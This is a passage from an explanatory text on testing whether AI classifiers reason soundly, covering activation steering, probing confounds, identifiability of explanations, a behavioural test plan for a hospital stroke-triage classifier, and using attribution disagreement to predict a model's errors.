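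Steerling-8B scores each input word by how much the output changes when a placeholder replaces it. This is a form of leave-one-out, so it has the same problem when signs of stroke overlap.

### Changing a model's internal activations

Researchers can also test whether information inside a model affects its output by changing the model's activations while it runs and checking whether its answer changes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on 400 medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the hazards, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65.

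Basu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate the hazards from the harmless cases. The probe had an AUROC of 0.982 on Qwen's activations. They concluded that the activations contained nearly all the information Qwen needed, but that Qwen did not use it in its answers.

However, the probe may have distinguished the sources of the cases instead of recognising hazards. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

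The researchers then tried to correct the models' mistakes. They switched off some of Steerling-8B's concepts. In Qwen, they strengthened hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into simpler parts. They also shifted Qwen's activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones.

| Change to the activations | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
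|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off 20 hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Strengthen 20 hazard features | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shift towards "detected" at layer 22, strength 1 | Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Shift towards "detected" at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The random concepts are an essential control, because without them 17 corrections might have looked like evidence that the hazard concepts controlled the answer. Strangely, switching hazard concepts off also worked better than switching them on. This may be because the exact formula applies to the score of one token, while Basu and colleagues searched whole replies for keywords. Steerling-8B's original replies also involved random word choices, so some answers might have changed anyway.

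The strongest shift worked best but left three quarters of Qwen's missed hazards uncorrected. This is weak evidence for or against sound reasoning, because a model can reason soundly without being easy to steer.

If random changes of the same size had much less effect, a successful intervention would show that a representation affects the answer, but not that it responds to the right things.

### Many explanations can fit the same observations

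In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued that many failures of explanation methods occur because the available observations fit several different explanations. They treat an explanation as a simplified model used to answer questions about the real one. Its error is the average gap between answers based on it and answers based on the real model. An explanation is identifiable if every other candidate has a higher error.

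Suppose the real classifier is the OR classifier, which needs only one sign of stroke, and researchers test it only on a note with both signs. The OR and AND explanations both correctly predict 0.95, so both have zero error. Also testing the classifier on the note without "slurred" separates them, because the AND explanation is wrong by 0.90 on that note. Its average error over the two notes is 0.45. Testing more notes with both signs would not have separated the two explanations.

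Méloux and colleagues turn their proposed comparison with random networks into a statistical test. If B random networks produce k results at least as good as the real one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

One experiment compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on randomised copies of it. Probes that detected whether a film review was positive beat guessing on every layer, but none did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did do significantly better in the middle layers. The comparison therefore removes some false findings without rejecting everything. But the "droop" rule would also pass this test, because a classifier learns that rule in training and a random network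 does not have it.

Méloux and colleagues report that experiments on a model's internals have similar limits. Networks often contain several pathways that can produce the same output. When researchers disable one, another may take over, which McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect. The disabled part then looks unimportant, just as "droop" does when leave-one-out deletes it and "slurred" remains. Researchers who look for a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour may also find several that do. In exhaustive studies of very small networks, researchers have found incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the networks were random.

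Méloux and colleagues consider the effect of changing one component to be well defined, but this effect does not show that the model performs the task in that component. They also consider accuracy on a stated kind of input to be well defined. Tests of behaviour therefore suit the hospital better, since it needs to know how the classifier answers altered notes but not which pathway it uses. However, any such test covers a limited number of notes, so some bad rules will always fit the results.

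### A test plan for the triage classifier

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that its classifier uses sound reasoning to recognise strokes. Before testing, the staff should list the crude rules they want to rule out and decide how many errors they will accept. Clinicians then write several versions of each stroke note and agree on the correct answers before anyone sees the classifier's output.

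The table shows six versions of one note and whether each of four crude rules gets them right. One rule outputs "immediate" if the note contains "droop", another if it contains "droop" without "no" before it, a third if it contains both "droop" and "slurred", and the fourth if it contains the registration code "R1". Every version except the last contains the code.

| Version of the note | Correct answer | "Droop" | "Droop" without "no" | "Droop" and "slurred" | "R1" |
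|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden facial droop, slurred speech | Immediate | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| No facial droop, speech normal | Not immediate | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Face suddenly sagging on one side, words garbled | Immediate | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Sudden facial droop, speech normal | Immediate | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Facial droop and slurred speech unchanged since 2018, needs a prescription | Not immediate | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
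| First version without the code | Immediate | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

All four rules get the first version right, and for three of them the attribution would highlight a real sign of stroke, but each rule gets at least two of the other versions wrong. Two of the rules would pass the negation test, so the plan needs several kinds of edit.

The hospital could test the classifier on edited versions of 100 stroke notes, with neutral rewordings as a control. Repeated failure on one kind of edit would count against soundness. If the classifier still answered "immediate" for 40 of the 100 notes edited to deny any facial droop, while neutral rewording changed only two answers, the hospital should reject the claim of sound reasoning, however sensible the highlights look. A few scattered errors would be a reason to doubt the classifier's reliability, but they would not point to a particular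 bad rule.

Passing every version would be good but limited evidence. A model with no failures in 100 independent notes could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The staff should also record the model's probabilities, because an irrelevant cue can shift a probability without changing the answer on a clear-cut note.

Attributions can help the staff choose what to edit. On Delaunay's stroke note, KernelSHAP ranked "ambulance" second, so the staff should replace the ambulance with a car and check whether the model's output changes. They have to decide beforehand whether arrival by ambulance is a legitimate reason for urgency, or they may be tempted to excuse whatever result they get.

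The next step is to test the classifier on unedited notes in which the suspected cues no longer match the answer, including notes from another hospital. If the supplier explains the classifier's rule, nurses can use the explanation to predict the classifier's answers on new edited notes. The hospital would need access to the model's internals only if it wanted to trace the cause of a failure. Passing these tests supports a claim of sound reasoning only about strokes in notes like these, and the hospital should repeat the tests when the supplier updates the classifier.

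### Using disagreement between attributions to predict errors

Attributions can also help predict a model's errors without anyone judging whether the attributions look sensible. The most favourable recent evidence comes from a June 2026 study by Dasula and colleagues, in which Qwen 2.5 7B predicted acute kidney injury and its stated confidence hardly varied.

They trained XGBoost, a conventional model for tables of data, on 8,000 hospital admissions. For each of 300 other patients, they used SHAP to find the five features that mattered most to XGBoost's prediction, and asked Qwen to rank its own five. They measured disagreement as

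disagreement = 1 − τ

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation. Identical rankings score 0 and opposite rankings score 2. They also recorded how many features the two lists shared, whether the top features matched, and whether the models agreed about which features raised the risk.

A separate program, the calibrator, used these measures and both models' confidence to estimate the probability that Qwen was right. Dasula and colleagues used cross-validation to test it on cases left out of its training. When Qwen was given four worked examples, the calibrator's AUROC was 0.710, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's stated confidence, and the calibrator cut the ECE from 0.254 to 0.080.

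For 77% of the 300 patients, the calibrator correctly predicted whether Qwen was right. Qwen was right for 68.3% of them, so always predicting "right" would have been correct equally often. The calibrator was correct for about 26 more patients than that.

This differs from the hospital's argument because the researchers tested the link with accuracy instead of relying on doctors to find Qwen's features convincing. The calibrator learned from cases with known outcomes, and its estimates could have proved useless on the remaining cases. Even if Qwen's lists were unfaithful, they could still help predict its errors, much as random punctuation did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. This matters because Qwen generated the lists itself, and nobody computed them from its behaviour.

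The study does not show how much the attributions contributed to the improvement. The calibrator also used XGBoost's confidence, which alone could have produced part of the gain, and Dasula and colleagues do not report results for a calibrator without the attribution measures.

Agreement is also less informative when someone produces it artificially. Adding XGBoost's SHAP features to Qwen's prompt, without worked examples, raised the average overlap between the two models' feature lists from 0.145 to 0.658. Qwen had largely copied the list, and its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

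A hospital with both models would usually do better following XGBoost, which was right for 82.3% of the 300 patients. Qwen was right and XGBoost wrong for only nine. Before using the calibrator as a warning system, the hospital would have to check it on its own patients, because the link between disagreement and error could differ there.
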